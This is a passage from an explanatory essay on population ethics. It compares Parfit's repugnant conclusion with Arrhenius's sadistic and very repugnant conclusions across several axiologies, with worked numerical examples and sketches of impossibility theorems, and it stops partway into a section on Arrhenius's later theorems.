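# The sadistic and very repugnant conclusions as rivals to Parfit's repugnant conclusion

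## The three conclusions and the theories that imply them

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy about choices that affect how many people will ever live and who they will be. A couple deciding whether to have another child faces such a choice, and so does a government whose climate policy will change how many people the planet can support. The field centres on population axiologies, which are theories that rank possible populations as better, worse or equally good. Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* set much of the agenda. Parfit argued that the simplest axiology, which ranks populations by their total welfare, leads to what he called the repugnant conclusion: an enormous population of lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller population of excellent lives.

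Philosophers and economists have since built many theories to avoid the repugnant conclusion, but nearly all of them have some other unwelcome implication. The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named two implications that now serve as rivals to Parfit's. The sadistic conclusion is that adding suffering people to a population can be better than adding happy ones, and it follows from several of the theories designed to avoid Parfit's conclusion. The very repugnant conclusion is that enough lives barely worth living can make up for any amount of terrible suffering, and it follows from the total view. Whether Parfit's conclusion is the least bad of the three depends partly on which theories imply which conclusions, most of which can be worked out with simple arithmetic.

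### The definitions

Welfare means how well a whole life goes for the person living it. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, sets zero at the welfare of a life that contains nothing good or bad for the person. A life at that level is neutral, a better life has positive welfare, and a worse one has negative welfare. Which lives are above or below zero depends on one's theory of welfare. A hedonist, who counts only pleasure and pain, would probably call a life of a few happy days worth living, while someone who counts other goods too might not. In the examples below, 100 stands for an excellent life, 0.1 for a life barely worth living and −100 for a terrible one.

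A life at 0.1 need not be drab. Following Parfit, Arrhenius says such a life may contain ecstasies that only just outweigh its agonies, or its good things may all be of poor quality, such as potatoes and Muzak. In *Population axiology*, Greaves defines a population to include everyone who is ever born, however far in the past or future, and holds fixed any value other than welfare, such as whether people get what they deserve.

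The three conclusions then run as follows.

The repugnant conclusion is that, for any population in which everyone has very high welfare, there is a better, larger population in which everyone has very low but positive welfare.

The sadistic conclusion is that it can be better to add a group of people with negative welfare to a population than to add a group with positive welfare, when neither addition affects anyone else.

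The very repugnant conclusion is that for any population in which everyone has the same very high welfare, and any number of people with very negative welfare, there is some number of people with very low positive welfare who, together with the sufferers, would form a better population than the happy one.

Parfit's original wording, quoted in *The repugnant conclusion* (Arrhenius, Ryberg and Tännsjö 2006), began from any population of at least ten billion people; later versions omit the number. Arrhenius (2000) named the sadistic conclusion as part of a theorem that several plausible conditions cannot all hold. Arrhenius named the very repugnant conclusion in *The very repugnant conclusion* (2003) and restated it in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011) while proving a stronger theorem.

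The sadistic conclusion is an existence claim, so a theory implies it if there is even one case of it, however odd. The repugnant and very repugnant conclusions are universal claims, so a single exception is enough to avoid them. *Revisiting variable-value population principles* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga 2022) constructs a theory that avoids the repugnant conclusion only formally. It ranks every population of one person above every population of two or more, and lets total welfare decide all other comparisons. The theory avoids the repugnant conclusion because it ranks one person at welfare 100 above any larger population. But it still ranks a large enough population at 0.1 above a million people at 100, which is the verdict people objected to. It also ranks one person in agony above a million happy people. The theories discussed below that avoid the repugnant conclusion do so in a more substantial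 way.

The very repugnant conclusion is also logically stronger than Parfit's. If a large population of barely good lives together with a billion terrible ones is better than some happy population, then the barely good lives alone are presumably better still, which gives Parfit's conclusion. Parfit's conclusion does not imply the very repugnant one, because someone could hold that barely good lives can outweigh excellent ones but can never make up for a terrible one.

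The Mere Addition Principle holds that adding people with positive welfare, without affecting anyone else, never makes an outcome worse. As Greaves presents the case for it, the added people are if anything glad to be alive and hurt nobody, so it is hard to see how their existence could make things worse. Still, many philosophers give it up on reflection, and Arrhenius reports that Parfit had doubts about it in cases where the added people would be much worse off than everyone else.

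Anyone who accepts the principle, and also accepts that adding people with negative welfare always makes things worse, avoids the sadistic conclusion. Adding happy people leaves the outcome at least as good as it was, and adding miserable people makes it worse, so adding the miserable people cannot be better. A theory on which adding happy people sometimes makes the outcome worse may imply the sadistic conclusion.

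### The total view

The total view adds up everyone's welfare. Writing w₁, w₂ and so on for the welfare of each of the n people in a population, its value is

V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ.

Ranking populations by total welfare implies the repugnant conclusion, even with small numbers. Sakamoto (2025), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, compares ten people at welfare level 10 with 101 people at level 1. The larger group ranks higher because its total is 101, while the smaller group's is 100. However large the happier population's total, enough people at any positive level will exceed it.

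The very repugnant conclusion adds suffering to Parfit's comparison. Suppose the happy population is a million people at 100, for a total of 100 million. The alternative contains a billion people at −100, for a total of −100 billion, plus some number of people at 0.1. For the alternative to have the higher total, the welfare of the people at 0.1 must offset the 100 billion of suffering and exceed the 100 million of happiness, so it must add up to more than 100.1 billion. That takes more than 1.001 trillion people. A trillion of them offset the suffering, and the remaining billion or so are as many as Parfit's original comparison would have required. More suffering raises the number needed, but that number is always finite, so, as Arrhenius points out, the result holds however badly the victims suffer and however many of them there are.

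The total view does not imply the sadistic conclusion, because every positive life raises the sum and every negative life lowers it. Some people see a further problem in this, because each extra happy person then counts as an improvement, which seems to give us at least some moral reason to create happy people. Greaves notes that many resist even that weak implication.

### Escapes that lead to the sadistic conclusion

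The most obvious alternative is the average view, which ranks populations by mean welfare:

V = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n.

Average utilitarianism ranks populations by their mean welfare, so it avoids the repugnant conclusion. If everyone in a population has a welfare of 0.1, the mean is 0.1 regardless of the population's size, so it always ranks below a population in which everyone has a welfare of 100. Adding terrible lives lowers the mean further, so average utilitarianism also avoids the very repugnant conclusion.

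Suppose a population consists of ten people at 100. Adding ten people at 50, whose lives are good by any ordinary standard, lowers the mean to 75. Adding one person at −50 lowers it only to about 86. On the average view, it is therefore better to add the person whose life is worse than nothing. This happens because many people somewhat below the average can lower it more than one person far below it.

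The same reasoning also fails when everyone is miserable. If a hundred people live at −100 and a hundred more are created at −50, the mean rises from −100 to −75, so on the average view, creating a hundred wretched lives is an improvement. Parfit had argued against the view using a similar case, in which the inhabitants of a hell could have children who would suffer slightly less than they do.

Yew-Kwang Ng, an economist, tried a compromise. Ng's theory X′ keeps the average but multiplies it by a number that grows with population size, at a slowing rate:

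V = f(n) × average welfare, where f(n) = 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹ and k lies between 0 and 1.

The theory multiplies average welfare by a factor to which the first person adds 1, the second adds k, the third adds k², and so on, so the factor never exceeds 1/(1 − k). It therefore values small populations roughly as the total view does and large ones roughly as the average view does. If k = 0.9, the factor never exceeds 10. A population whose members all have welfare 0.1 then can't have a value above 1, however large, while one person with welfare 100 has a value of 100, so the repugnant conclusion does not follow. The very repugnant conclusion does not follow either, since adding terrible lives only lowers the average.

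Arrhenius's counterexample uses k = 0.9 and a population of one person at 100. Adding two people at 1 gives an average of 34 and a multiplier of 2.71, for a value of about 92. Adding one person at −1 gives an average of 49.5 and a multiplier of 1.9, for a value of about 94. The unhappy life is the better addition. (Adding nobody is best of all, at 100.)

Ng accepted that the theory violates the Mere Addition Principle, but replied that with k close to 1 it still satisfies the principle in the more compelling cases, where the newcomers are not much worse off than the existing people and the population is not yet very large. This is true, but Arrhenius answers that the violations recur once the population is big enough, and that moving k towards 1 makes the theory behave more like the total view even for large populations, with verdicts close to the repugnant conclusion. Like the average view,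 Theory X′ can also count adding miserable people as an improvement. In the case of the hundred people at −100, adding the hundred at −50 raises the population's value from about −1,000 to about −750.

Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson took a different route in the 1980s, one that leaves averages out altogether. On their critical-level view each life counts for its welfare minus a fixed positive level c:

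V = (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c).

If c is 10, a life at 0.1 counts as −9.9, and a huge crowd of such lives is very bad, so neither the repugnant nor the very repugnant conclusion follows. The problem is that the theory subtracts value for every life between 0 and 10, even though these lives have positive welfare. A hundred additional lives at 8 count for −200 in total, while five additional lives at −20 count for −150. The theory therefore implies that it is better to add the five people who suffer.

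The critical-level view also implies a stronger version of the sadistic conclusion, which Arrhenius calls the strong sadistic conclusion and later writers call the very sadistic conclusion. It is the claim that for any population of people with negative welfare, however terrible, some population of people with positive welfare is worse. With c at 10, a billion people at −100 count for −110 billion, and more than 55 billion people at 8 count for less than that. This result does not depend on a background population. The average view and theory X′ avoid the very sadistic conclusion because they always give a positive value to a population made up only of positive lives, and so rank it above any population made up only of negative lives.

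Moving the critical level does not help much. If it is low, the theory implies something close to the repugnant conclusion, that for any happy population, a large enough population with lives just above the critical level is better. If it is high, those lives are good enough that this implication is no longer repugnant, but then, as Greaves observes, the theory counts adding some quite good lives as bad.

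Rank-discounted utilitarianism, a more recent family of theories, orders people from worst off to best off and gives each successive person a smaller weight. Asheim and Zuber (2014), in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion*, show that it avoids both the repugnant and the very sadistic conclusions. The value of adding more lives at a low positive level is again capped. If each weight is 0.9 times the one before, the weights can never add up to more than 10, so any number of people at welfare level 0.1 are never worth more than 1 in total. Terrible lives come first in the order and can only lower a population's value, so the theory also avoids the very repugnant conclusion.

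The theory still implies the plain sadistic conclusion. In its simplest version, welfare enters the sum directly and the critical level is zero. Suppose again that the population starts with one person at 100. Adding two people at 1 gives an ordering of 1, 1, 100 with weights 1, 0.9 and 0.81, for a value of 82.9. Adding one person at −1 instead gives −1 plus 90, or 89. The two happy people lower the value more because both come before the best-off person in the ordering, which reduces that person's weight to 0.81 rather than 0.9. Asheim and Zuber acknowledge the same mechanism when they grant that their theory violates the Mere Addition Principle.

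Because the weights shrink, anyone with a hundred worse-off people ahead of them in the line gets a weight of about 0.00003, so the better off hardly count in a large population. Rankings can also flip when both populations grow by the same factor. One person at 1 and another at 4 have a value of 4.6, compared with 3.8 for two people at 2. With ten copies of each pair, the equal population has the higher value, about 17.6 compared with 15.6. Asheim and Zuber (2018), in *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics*, defend giving up scale-independence in this way, and accept that evaluating a policy then requires knowing about people it does not affect.

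### Theories that avoid all three

Bossert and colleagues prove that the clash between the repugnant and sadistic conclusions extends well beyond these formulas. Their result covers theories that value a perfectly equal population by multiplying the distance of its welfare from some reference level by a factor that never falls as the population grows. The theories must also imply that any small group's departure from the common welfare level stops mattering once enough people are at that level. Every such theory that avoids the repugnant conclusion implies the sadistic one. A theory can avoid both by letting a few people, either the best off or the worst off, keep mattering however large the population is, and there is a known theory of each kind.

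Theodore Sider's geometrism gives the lasting influence to the best off (and, among people with negative welfare, to the very worst off). It splits the population in two. People with positive or neutral welfare line up from best to worst, people with negative welfare line up from worst to best, and weights shrink along each line:

GV = (u₁ + k·u₂ + k²·u₃ + …) + (v₁ + k·v₂ + k²·v₃ + …),

where the u's are the non-negative welfare levels, the v's are the negative ones and k again lies between 0 and 1. The ceiling on the weights blocks the repugnant conclusion as before, and terrible lives can only subtract. The gain over theory X′ shows up when someone joins. Sider (1991), in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, proves that adding a positive life always raises the value. The newcomer pushes some people one place down the line, but each place then holds someone at least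 as well off as its previous occupant, and there is one extra place at the end. The same argument in reverse shows that adding a negative life always lowers the value. Geometrism therefore satisfies the Mere Addition Principle, and the sadistic conclusion cannot arise.

The drawback of geometrism is that it can favor inequality. With k = 0.9, one person at 100 and another at 20 have a value of 118. If both are at 62 instead, welfare is more equal and the total is larger, but the value drops slightly, to 117.8. Hardly anyone thinks that inequality is good in itself, let alone good enough to justify a loss of welfare. Arrhenius adds an objection that he credits to Krister Bykvist. In a world where many people are already in torment, one more tormented life has almost no weight, while the first life barely worth living has full weight, so geometrism implies that we should create both. Sider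 never endorsed the theory, but used it as a counterexample to James Hudson's claim that every compromise between the total and average views must violate the mere addition principle.

Under maximin, at the opposite extreme, the value of a population is the welfare of its worst-off member. A crowd at 0.1 is therefore worse than any population at 100, and a population containing anyone at −100 is worse still, so maximin implies neither the repugnant nor the very repugnant conclusion. It also avoids the sadistic conclusion, because adding people with negative welfare never leaves the worst-off person better off than adding people with positive welfare would. The two additions are equally good if someone in the original population is worse off than all the newcomers, but the sadistic conclusion requires adding the people with negative welfare to be better.

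But maximin gives the worst-off person absolute priority. It ranks a trillion people at 100 plus one person at −1 below a trillion and one people at 0.1. Arrhenius thinks this kind of ranking disqualifies a theory, because it allows no trade-off between a slight harm to one person and enormous benefits to everyone else. Asheim and Zuber point to the related oddity that maximin ranks a single person at 51 above any population whose worst-off member is at 50, however large that population is and however happy its other members are.

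Sakamoto has since constructed further rankings that avoid both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions while satisfying several standard axioms of welfare economics. One adds a bounded function of total welfare to a kind of average that falls to zero if even one person is at or below neutral. Another compares negative welfare first and considers positive welfare only to break ties. Both also avoid the very repugnant conclusion, because terrible lives reduce the average to zero on the first ranking and decide the comparison on the second. Sakamoto nevertheless calls the results unacceptable, because on the first ranking, adding one neutral life to a population of trillions of happy people eliminates the averaged part of its value, and on the second, no gain to the happy, however large, can make up for one additional life slightly below neutral.

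The table compares the theories using the three conclusions as defined above, on the assumption that lives barely worth living fall below the critical level. Spears and Budolfson argue in *Repugnant conclusions* that the first column looks different once both options include the same unaffected people.

| Theory | Repugnant conclusion | Sadistic conclusion | Very repugnant conclusion | Other main cost |
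|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | Yes | No | Yes | Counts every extra happy life as an improvement, which many people deny |
| Average view | No | Yes | No | Adding miserable people to a still more miserable population can be an improvement |
| Ng's theory X′ | No | Yes | No | The same as for the average view |
| Critical-level view | No | Yes | No | Some population of positive lives is worse than any given population of terrible ones |
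| Rank-discounted utilitarianism | No | Yes | No | The better off in a large population hardly count, and copying both populations can reverse their ranking |
| Sider's GV | No | No | No | Favours inequality, even at the cost of total welfare |
| Maximin | No | No | No | Gives the worst-off person absolute priority |

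## Is the sadistic conclusion worse than the repugnant one?

Of the six theories in the table that avoid the repugnant conclusion, four imply the sadistic one. Some philosophers, among them Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer, think we should accept the repugnant conclusion instead. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023) set out the case in *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism.

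Defenders of the repugnant conclusion argue that the intuition against it may be unreliable. People are bad at adding up huge numbers of small values. They may also picture a life barely worth living as a bad life, or imagine themselves in one of the two populations and prefer the happier one out of self-interest. Defenders also argue that the total view satisfies every other principle in the standard impossibility theorems, so someone who accepts the repugnant conclusion can keep them all, while someone who rejects it has to give up at least one.

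This helps the total view only if rejecting the repugnant conclusion leads to something worse. Several theorems show that it is hard to avoid both the repugnant and sadistic conclusions, but whether the sadistic conclusion is worse depends on which cases of it a theory implies, since some are much milder than others.

### Arrhenius's theorem

Ng gave a short argument for the repugnant conclusion that doesn't assume the total view. It starts with a million people at welfare level 100 and adds a billion at 0.1. The Mere Addition Principle implies that the result is no worse. An equally large population with everyone at 0.2 would have more total welfare, higher average welfare and no inequality, since the mixed population's average is slightly below 0.2. It is hard to deny that the equal population is better. It follows that about a billion people at 0.2 are better than a million at 100.

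Many people respond by giving up the Mere Addition Principle, as Parfit did for cases like this one. Arrhenius therefore leaves the principle out of the theorem and relies on three weaker conditions:

- Dominance: if two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than anyone in the other, the happier population is better.
- Addition: if it is bad to add some people who are worse off than the existing population, it is at least as bad to add a larger number who are worse off still.
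- Minimal non-extreme priority: for some number n, adding n people with very high welfare and one person with slightly negative welfare is at least as good as adding n + 1 people with very low positive welfare.

The theorem is that any complete ranking of populations that meets these conditions implies the repugnant conclusion, the sadistic conclusion or the anti-egalitarian conclusion. The anti-egalitarian conclusion is that a perfectly equal population can be worse than an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare.

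To prove this, Arrhenius supposes that some theory meets the conditions and avoids all three conclusions. If the repugnant conclusion is false, some happy population is at least as good as any number of barely good lives. Let that population be a million people at welfare level 100, and let n be 1,000.

Suppose we add a billion and a thousand people at 0.3 to the happy million. The average is now just under 0.4, so a population of the same size with everyone at 0.4 is at least as good, and the happy million are at least as good as that. Adding the billion is therefore no improvement. Suppose instead we add only 1,001 people, at 0.4. If this were worse than adding the billion, it would also be worse than adding nobody. The addition condition would then imply that adding the billion is at least as bad as adding the 1,001, which contradicts the assumption. So adding the 1,001 is at least as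 good as adding the billion.

The rest of the proof is a chain of comparisons:

1. About a billion people at 0.2 are at least as good as the happy million plus another thousand people at 100 and a billion at 0.1, because the equal population has the higher average.
2. That mixed population is at least as good as the same one with a single slightly unhappy person in place of the billion at 0.1, because the sadistic conclusion is false.
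3. The population with the unhappy person is at least as good as the happy million plus 1,001 people at 0.4, by the priority condition.
4. The happy million plus those 1,001 people are at least as good as the happy million plus a billion and a thousand people at 0.3, as shown above.
5. This last population is the same size as the one at 0.2 in step 1, and everyone in it is better off, so by dominance it is better.

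The population at 0.2 is then both at least as good as the last population and worse than it, which is impossible.

The theorem proves the conditions are inconsistent, but it doesn't settle which one to give up. Arrhenius did not conclude that we should accept the repugnant conclusion, and he found the existing arguments for accepting it unsatisfactory. He also noted that the philosopher Erik Carlson doubted whether the sadistic conclusion was unacceptable.

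### How bad are the sadistic cases?

Franz and Spears (2020) prove in *Mere Addition is equivalent to avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion* that, under a few weak assumptions, anyone who rejects the Mere Addition Principle must accept the sadistic conclusion.

Suppose that adding one person with positive welfare makes some population worse. Adding a neutral person instead must be worse still, since the two resulting populations differ only in that person's welfare. Franz and Spears then assume that if adding some number of people at a given level makes things worse, adding some larger number at that level is worse still. So adding several neutral people is worse than adding one. They also assume continuity, meaning that a small enough change in anyone's welfare doesn't reverse a strict ranking. We can therefore lower the one neutral person's welfare slightly below zero and raise the welfare of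 the several slightly above it, and adding the one will still be better, which is a case of the sadistic conclusion.

On the critical-level view with a level of 10, for instance, one neutral life counts for −10 and two count for −20. If the single life is instead at −1 and the other two are at 1 each, the additions count for −11 and −18, so adding the unhappy person is still better. Maximin avoids this result because it violates the assumption about larger numbers. Once a newcomer is the worst-off person, adding more people at the same level makes no difference.

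Franz and Spears suggest that their result may add pressure to accept the repugnant conclusion. I think it could just as well make the sadistic conclusion seem less bad. The proof only guarantees cases in which all the added lives are close to neutral. Anyone who agrees with Parfit that adding barely good lives can make things worse should not be shocked that adding several of them can be worse than adding one life slightly below neutral.

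But many theories imply much worse cases. The theorem by Bossert and colleagues covers theories on which small groups stop mattering in large enough populations, and its proof works however badly off the unhappy person is. Suppose the theory's reference level is 10 and a vast population lives at 20. Adding one person in agony hardly changes the population's value. Adding a far larger number of people at 9 makes the original population the small group, so the whole is worth about as much as if everyone were at 9, which is below the reference level. Adding the person in agony is therefore better. If the reference level is zero but the theory caps the value of population size, it behaves like the average view in large populations, so even adding good lives can be worse than adding one person in agony.

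Their theorem also covers some theories that Arrhenius's does not. On one such theory, a population's value is its median welfare multiplied by a capped function of its size. The theory violates the priority condition, so Arrhenius's theorem doesn't apply to it, but it still implies the sadistic conclusion.

The first of Sakamoto's rankings described earlier avoids both conclusions while being continuous and favouring transfers from the better off to the worse off. But no ranking can do all of this and also allow a large enough gain to the members of a happy population to make up for adding one neutral person.

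The proof starts with a theory that avoids the sadistic conclusion. Such a theory must rank adding one slightly happy person at least as high as adding many slightly unhappy people, and adding many slightly happy people at least as high as adding one slightly unhappy person. If we let all these welfare levels approach zero, continuity implies that adding one neutral person is exactly as good as adding many. Suppose we take any happy population, add one neutral person, and raise everyone else's welfare enough to compensate. We can then add as many neutral people as we like without making the outcome worse, and share the welfare equally. This produces an enormous population with barely good lives that is at least as good as the original, and a tiny increase in everyone's welfare makes it better than the original.

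Anyone who rejects the extra condition has to hold that, for some happy populations, no gain to the existing people could make up for adding one neutral life. That seems to me harder to accept than sadistic cases close to neutral.

Sakamoto proves another impossibility by strengthening both requirements. A theory must never rank adding the worse of two populations above adding the better one, and there must be no positive welfare level at which enough lives would be better than any given happy population. Given continuity, a mild preference for equality and a few other standard conditions, no theory can meet both requirements. This result is less troubling for critics of the repugnant conclusion, because the welfare level in the second requirement may be high.

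### The defence of critical levels

Walter Bossert accepts the sadistic conclusion in order to keep a positive critical level. Franz and Spears quote his reply that, to someone who supports such a level, the two additions the conclusion compares are "not very attractive to begin with".

Subramanian (2023), in *The Repugnant, the Sadistic, and Two 'Despotic' Conclusions in Population Ethics*, develops the reply that both additions in the sadistic conclusion are bad on the critical-level view, and ranking one as less bad does not endorse it. Calling one group's welfare positive makes adding them sound good, but people who find Parfit's conclusion repugnant already refuse to endorse adding large numbers of lives barely worth living. They should not mind refusing again when the alternative is adding a small number of bad lives.

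Subramanian quotes an example from Stuart Armstrong. Many people think it would be bad to create a large, permanent underclass whose lives are only just worth living. If so, some other bad outcomes must be less bad, and creating a single victim whose life is slightly worse than nothing might be one of them. The example is a little unfair, because an underclass brings to mind resentment and humiliation, which would affect everyone's welfare. A better test would be to imagine the extra people on a distant island, unknown to everyone else. I find it less obvious that their existence would be bad, though someone with Parfit's doubts about mere addition might still think so.

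Chappell and colleagues agree that "sadistic" is a misleading name when a theory reaches the conclusion by counting some good lives as bad, rather than by counting bad lives as good. They think the name better fits the average view's implication that adding miserable people to a still more miserable population makes things better.

I think this defence works for cases near neutral, but it is much less convincing when applied to the strong sadistic conclusion. For example, a critical level of 10 ranks a billion people at −100 above 56 billion people at 8. To defend that ranking, one has to hold that a world where everyone has a life worth living is worse than a world where everyone is in torment, which doesn't follow from the larger population being unattractive.

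The ranking is also hard to reconcile with a common reason for rejecting the repugnant conclusion, that tiny benefits should not add up to outweigh something of great importance. The critical-level view stops barely good lives from adding up to a great good by counting each of them as a small bad, but those small bads can add up to outweigh any amount of torment. The view's defenders can't easily appeal to our poor grasp of large numbers, since Chappell and colleagues use the same point to defend the repugnant conclusion. This doesn't settle the matter in favour of the total view, which also allows enough slight goods to outweigh terrible suffering.

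Subramanian proposes a compromise between a lower critical level, at which lives become better than barely worth living, and a higher one, at which they become decent. An evaluator would choose the level in between that minimises the combined discomfort of endorsing lives that are not decent and refusing to endorse lives that are better than barely worth living. If the two discomforts grow at the same rate, that level is the midpoint. This may be a sensible way to choose a critical level, but the level is positive, so the strong sadistic conclusion still follows.

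Arrhenius has another objection that involves no suffering. Suppose a hundred childless people live at 5. If they had a hundred children, the parents' welfare would rise to 6 and the children would also live at 6. Everyone would be equally well off, and better off than anyone in the childless population. But with a critical level of 10, the childless population counts for −500 and the larger one for −800, so it would be better not to have the children. Sakamoto points out a related problem with high critical levels, which is that one person exactly at the level is better than any number of people just below it. If the level is 10, one person at 10 is better than a billion at 9.9.

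### Critical ranges

One response is to replace the single critical level with a range. One population is then better than another only if it ranks higher at every critical level in the range. If each population ranks higher at some levels, the two are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

Suppose the range of critical levels runs from 0 to 10. At a critical level of 0, enough people with welfare of 0.1 are better than a million with welfare of 100, but at a critical level of 10 they are worse. The two populations are therefore incomparable, and the repugnant conclusion doesn't follow. The sadistic conclusion doesn't follow either, because at a critical level of 0, adding happy people is always better than adding unhappy ones. Chappell and colleagues think this kind of view faces less severe objections than the others they survey.

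But it also gives up verdicts that most people want. It doesn't imply that the million people at 100 are better than the enormous population at 0.1, though many critics of the repugnant conclusion believe they are. Nor does it imply that 56 billion people at 8 are better than a billion people at −100, since the billion in torment come out better at a critical level of 10. Avoiding the implication that the tormented population is better is an improvement, but I still expect a good theory to imply that it is worse.

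Chappell and colleagues describe a version of the view, based on work by Johan Gustafsson, on which lives within the range are neither good nor bad nor exactly neutral. The lives at 8 then no longer count as good, so the comparison sounds less alarming, but the two populations are still incomparable. If the range extends below zero, the same problem arises even with slightly negative lives. With a range from −10 to 10, enough lives at −1 are incomparable with a million at 100.

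Arrhenius doubts that a theory based only on welfare can justify so much incomparability. If we can compare different people's welfare, it is unclear why we could not compare a very happy population with a barely happy one. If we cannot compare people's welfare, far too many populations become incomparable. Other values, such as liberty, might explain some incomparability, but we can compare only populations that do equally well on those values.

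Lederman, Tarsney and Spears (2024) argue in *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?* that incomparability also causes trouble when outcomes are uncertain. In a version of their example, Ann will exist for certain, and a coin toss decides whether Ben and Cleo will. In the first lottery, either both Ben and Cleo exist or neither does, while in the second, exactly one of them exists. Everyone who exists has welfare 5. Each person has the same prospects in both lotteries, so the lotteries seem equally good, and if we make Ann slightly better off in the first, it seems better than the second.

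With a range from 0 to 10, however, the first lottery is better even though neither of its possible outcomes, three people or one, is at least as good as either outcome of the second, which always contains two. Lederman and colleagues consider a principle, Negative Dominance, that rules this out. Together with their other assumptions, it leaves only theories with a single critical level, which brings back the choice between the repugnant and the strong sadistic conclusions.

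A defender of critical ranges could reject Negative Dominance. I think that would be reasonable in this example, because the first lottery is better for Ann and just as good for Ben and Cleo, and that seems a stronger consideration than the principle.

### What surveys have found

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues ran nine experiments with 5,776 participants on how people judge hypothetical populations (*Population ethical intuitions*, 2022). Participants generally thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. They also cared about total and average welfare, and some of their judgements resembled the more disturbing implications of the average view. For example, they preferred adding suffering people to an already miserable world as long as this raised average welfare.

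Participants' preference for the population with the better total grew stronger when Caviola and colleagues prompted them to reflect. That gives the total view some support, but the main findings don't include a direct choice between the repugnant and sadistic conclusions. The results also make me more cautious about relying on immediate reactions to either conclusion, since many participants initially favoured creating more people who would suffer.

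## The very repugnant conclusion as an objection to the total view

The total view is the simplest way to accept the repugnant conclusion and avoid the sadistic one, but it also implies the very repugnant conclusion. In the earlier example, it ranks a million people with excellent lives below a billion people in torment plus a little over a trillion with lives barely worth living. The philosopher Christoph Fehige raised the problem in 1998, before Arrhenius had named it. *Minimalist axiologies and positive lives* (Ajantaival, 2021) quotes him asking how total utilitarians, once they give some value to every barely good life, can avoid saying that enough such lives make up for lives of torture.

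The usual defences of Parfit's repugnant conclusion apply only partly to the very repugnant conclusion. One defence is that we should distrust our intuitions because we are bad at adding up a trillion slight goods, and this applies equally to both conclusions. Another is that some people may reject Parfit's conclusion because they mistakenly picture barely good lives as bad. This defence is weaker for the very repugnant conclusion, which also involves lives of torment that people are right to picture as terrible.

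Barely good lives may also contain agony, as long as their ecstasies just outweigh it. Ajantaival (2022), in *Minimalist extended very repugnant conclusions are the least repugnant*, calls these rollercoaster lives and points out that the barely good lives in any of these comparisons could be of this kind. The repugnant conclusion then already favours a world in which everyone suffers terribly, so someone who accepts it on the total view can't easily reject the very repugnant conclusion because of the suffering it involves.

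Critical-level theorists can also bring the charge of sadism against the total view. If we have to add either a million excellent lives or a billion terrible ones along with enough barely good ones, the total view ranks the second option higher. This isn't a case of the sadistic conclusion, because most of the people in the second group have positive welfare, and the total view still counts the terrible lives as a loss. But the critical-level view also counts suffering lives as a loss. It ranks adding a few of them above adding many mediocre lives only because it counts the mediocre lives as a greater loss in total.

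The critical-level view has a milder version of the same problem, though. With a critical level of 10, a life at 10.1 adds 0.1 to the total, so a population with a little over 1.1 trillion of these lives and the billion in torment counts as better than the million at 100.

Defenders of the total view can also separate what is better from what we ought to do. Baker (2025), in *Non-Archimedean population axiologies*, is willing to entertain the idea that adding enough barely good lives would be better than relieving any amount of extreme suffering, but won't accept that we ought to create those lives rather than help people who already exist. This makes the total view easier to accept, but it doesn't solve the puzzle. Arrhenius argues that we can restate the impossibility theorems as claims about what we ought to choose, and that in some situations every option would then be wrong.

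### Giving suffering more weight

Arrhenius suggests that we might accept the repugnant conclusion but reject the very repugnant one by giving suffering more moral weight than happiness. Toby Ord describes a view of this kind, weak negative utilitarianism, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013). On this view, happiness can outweigh suffering, but it takes more than an equal amount of happiness to do so.

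However, no exchange rate is high enough. Suppose we multiply all negative welfare by a weight w before adding it up. Let H be the total welfare of the happy population, S the total suffering in the terrible lives and e the welfare of one barely good life. The terrible lives plus N barely good ones are better than the happy population if

N × e − w × S > H,

which means that

N > (H + w × S) / e.

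The right-hand side is finite for any finite w, so some number of barely good lives is always enough. In the earlier example, H is 100 million, S is 100 billion and e is 0.1. The number of barely good lives needed rises from about a trillion to about a quadrillion if suffering counts a thousand times as much as happiness, and to about a quintillion if it counts a million times as much.

A more complicated weighting, such as one that rises with the intensity of the suffering or the number of victims, doesn't help, because the terrible lives would still count for some finite negative amount. If barely good lives each add the same amount, and can add up to more than any happy population, they can also add up to more than any finite loss. So an additive theory of this kind can't accept Parfit's conclusion without also accepting the very repugnant one.

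To accept the repugnant conclusion but reject the very repugnant one, a theory needs a limit on what slight goods can outweigh. For example, it could rank populations first by how much torment they contain and use total welfare only to break ties. Enough barely good lives would then be better than any happy population, but not if they came with even one life of torment.

In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) derives an even stronger limit from two assumptions that many people would find plausible. One is that some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives just below neutral. The other is that adding any number of happy people makes the outcome worse if we also add enough lives just below neutral. Mogensen also assumes that the ranking is complete and transitive, and that unaffected people make no difference to it.

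If we assume that some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of slightly bad lives, then a single tortured life must be too. If one tortured life were no worse than k slightly bad lives, for some number k, then two would be no worse than 2k, three would be no worse than 3k, and so on, which would contradict the assumption. Since enough slightly bad lives outweigh any group of happy ones, a single tortured life does too.

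This limit seems to imply that it would be better if nobody were ever born again, however happy most people would be, because somebody in the future will almost certainly have a life of torture. Mogensen doesn't endorse the limit, and notes that its supporters could define torture so narrowly that perhaps nobody will ever have such a life. But slight goods could then outweigh all the suffering that falls short of the definition, including most of the suffering that makes the very repugnant conclusion so hard to accept.

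Some philosophers find support for a limit in Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. Mogensen thinks readers object because it is wrong to use the child this way, so their objection doesn't show that the city's happiness fails to outweigh the suffering. Mogensen doesn't react the same way to a case where the child lives in a distant country and the city could help only by sacrificing its happiness.

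### Arrhenius's later theorems

Defenders of the total view can answer Arrhenius's 2000 theorem by accepting the repugnant conclusion. That answer doesn't work against two later theorems, which concern the very repugnant conclusion instead.

The theorem of 2003 derives the very repugnant conclusion from four conditions. Thomas (2016), in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, gives a short proof, which goes roughly as follows:

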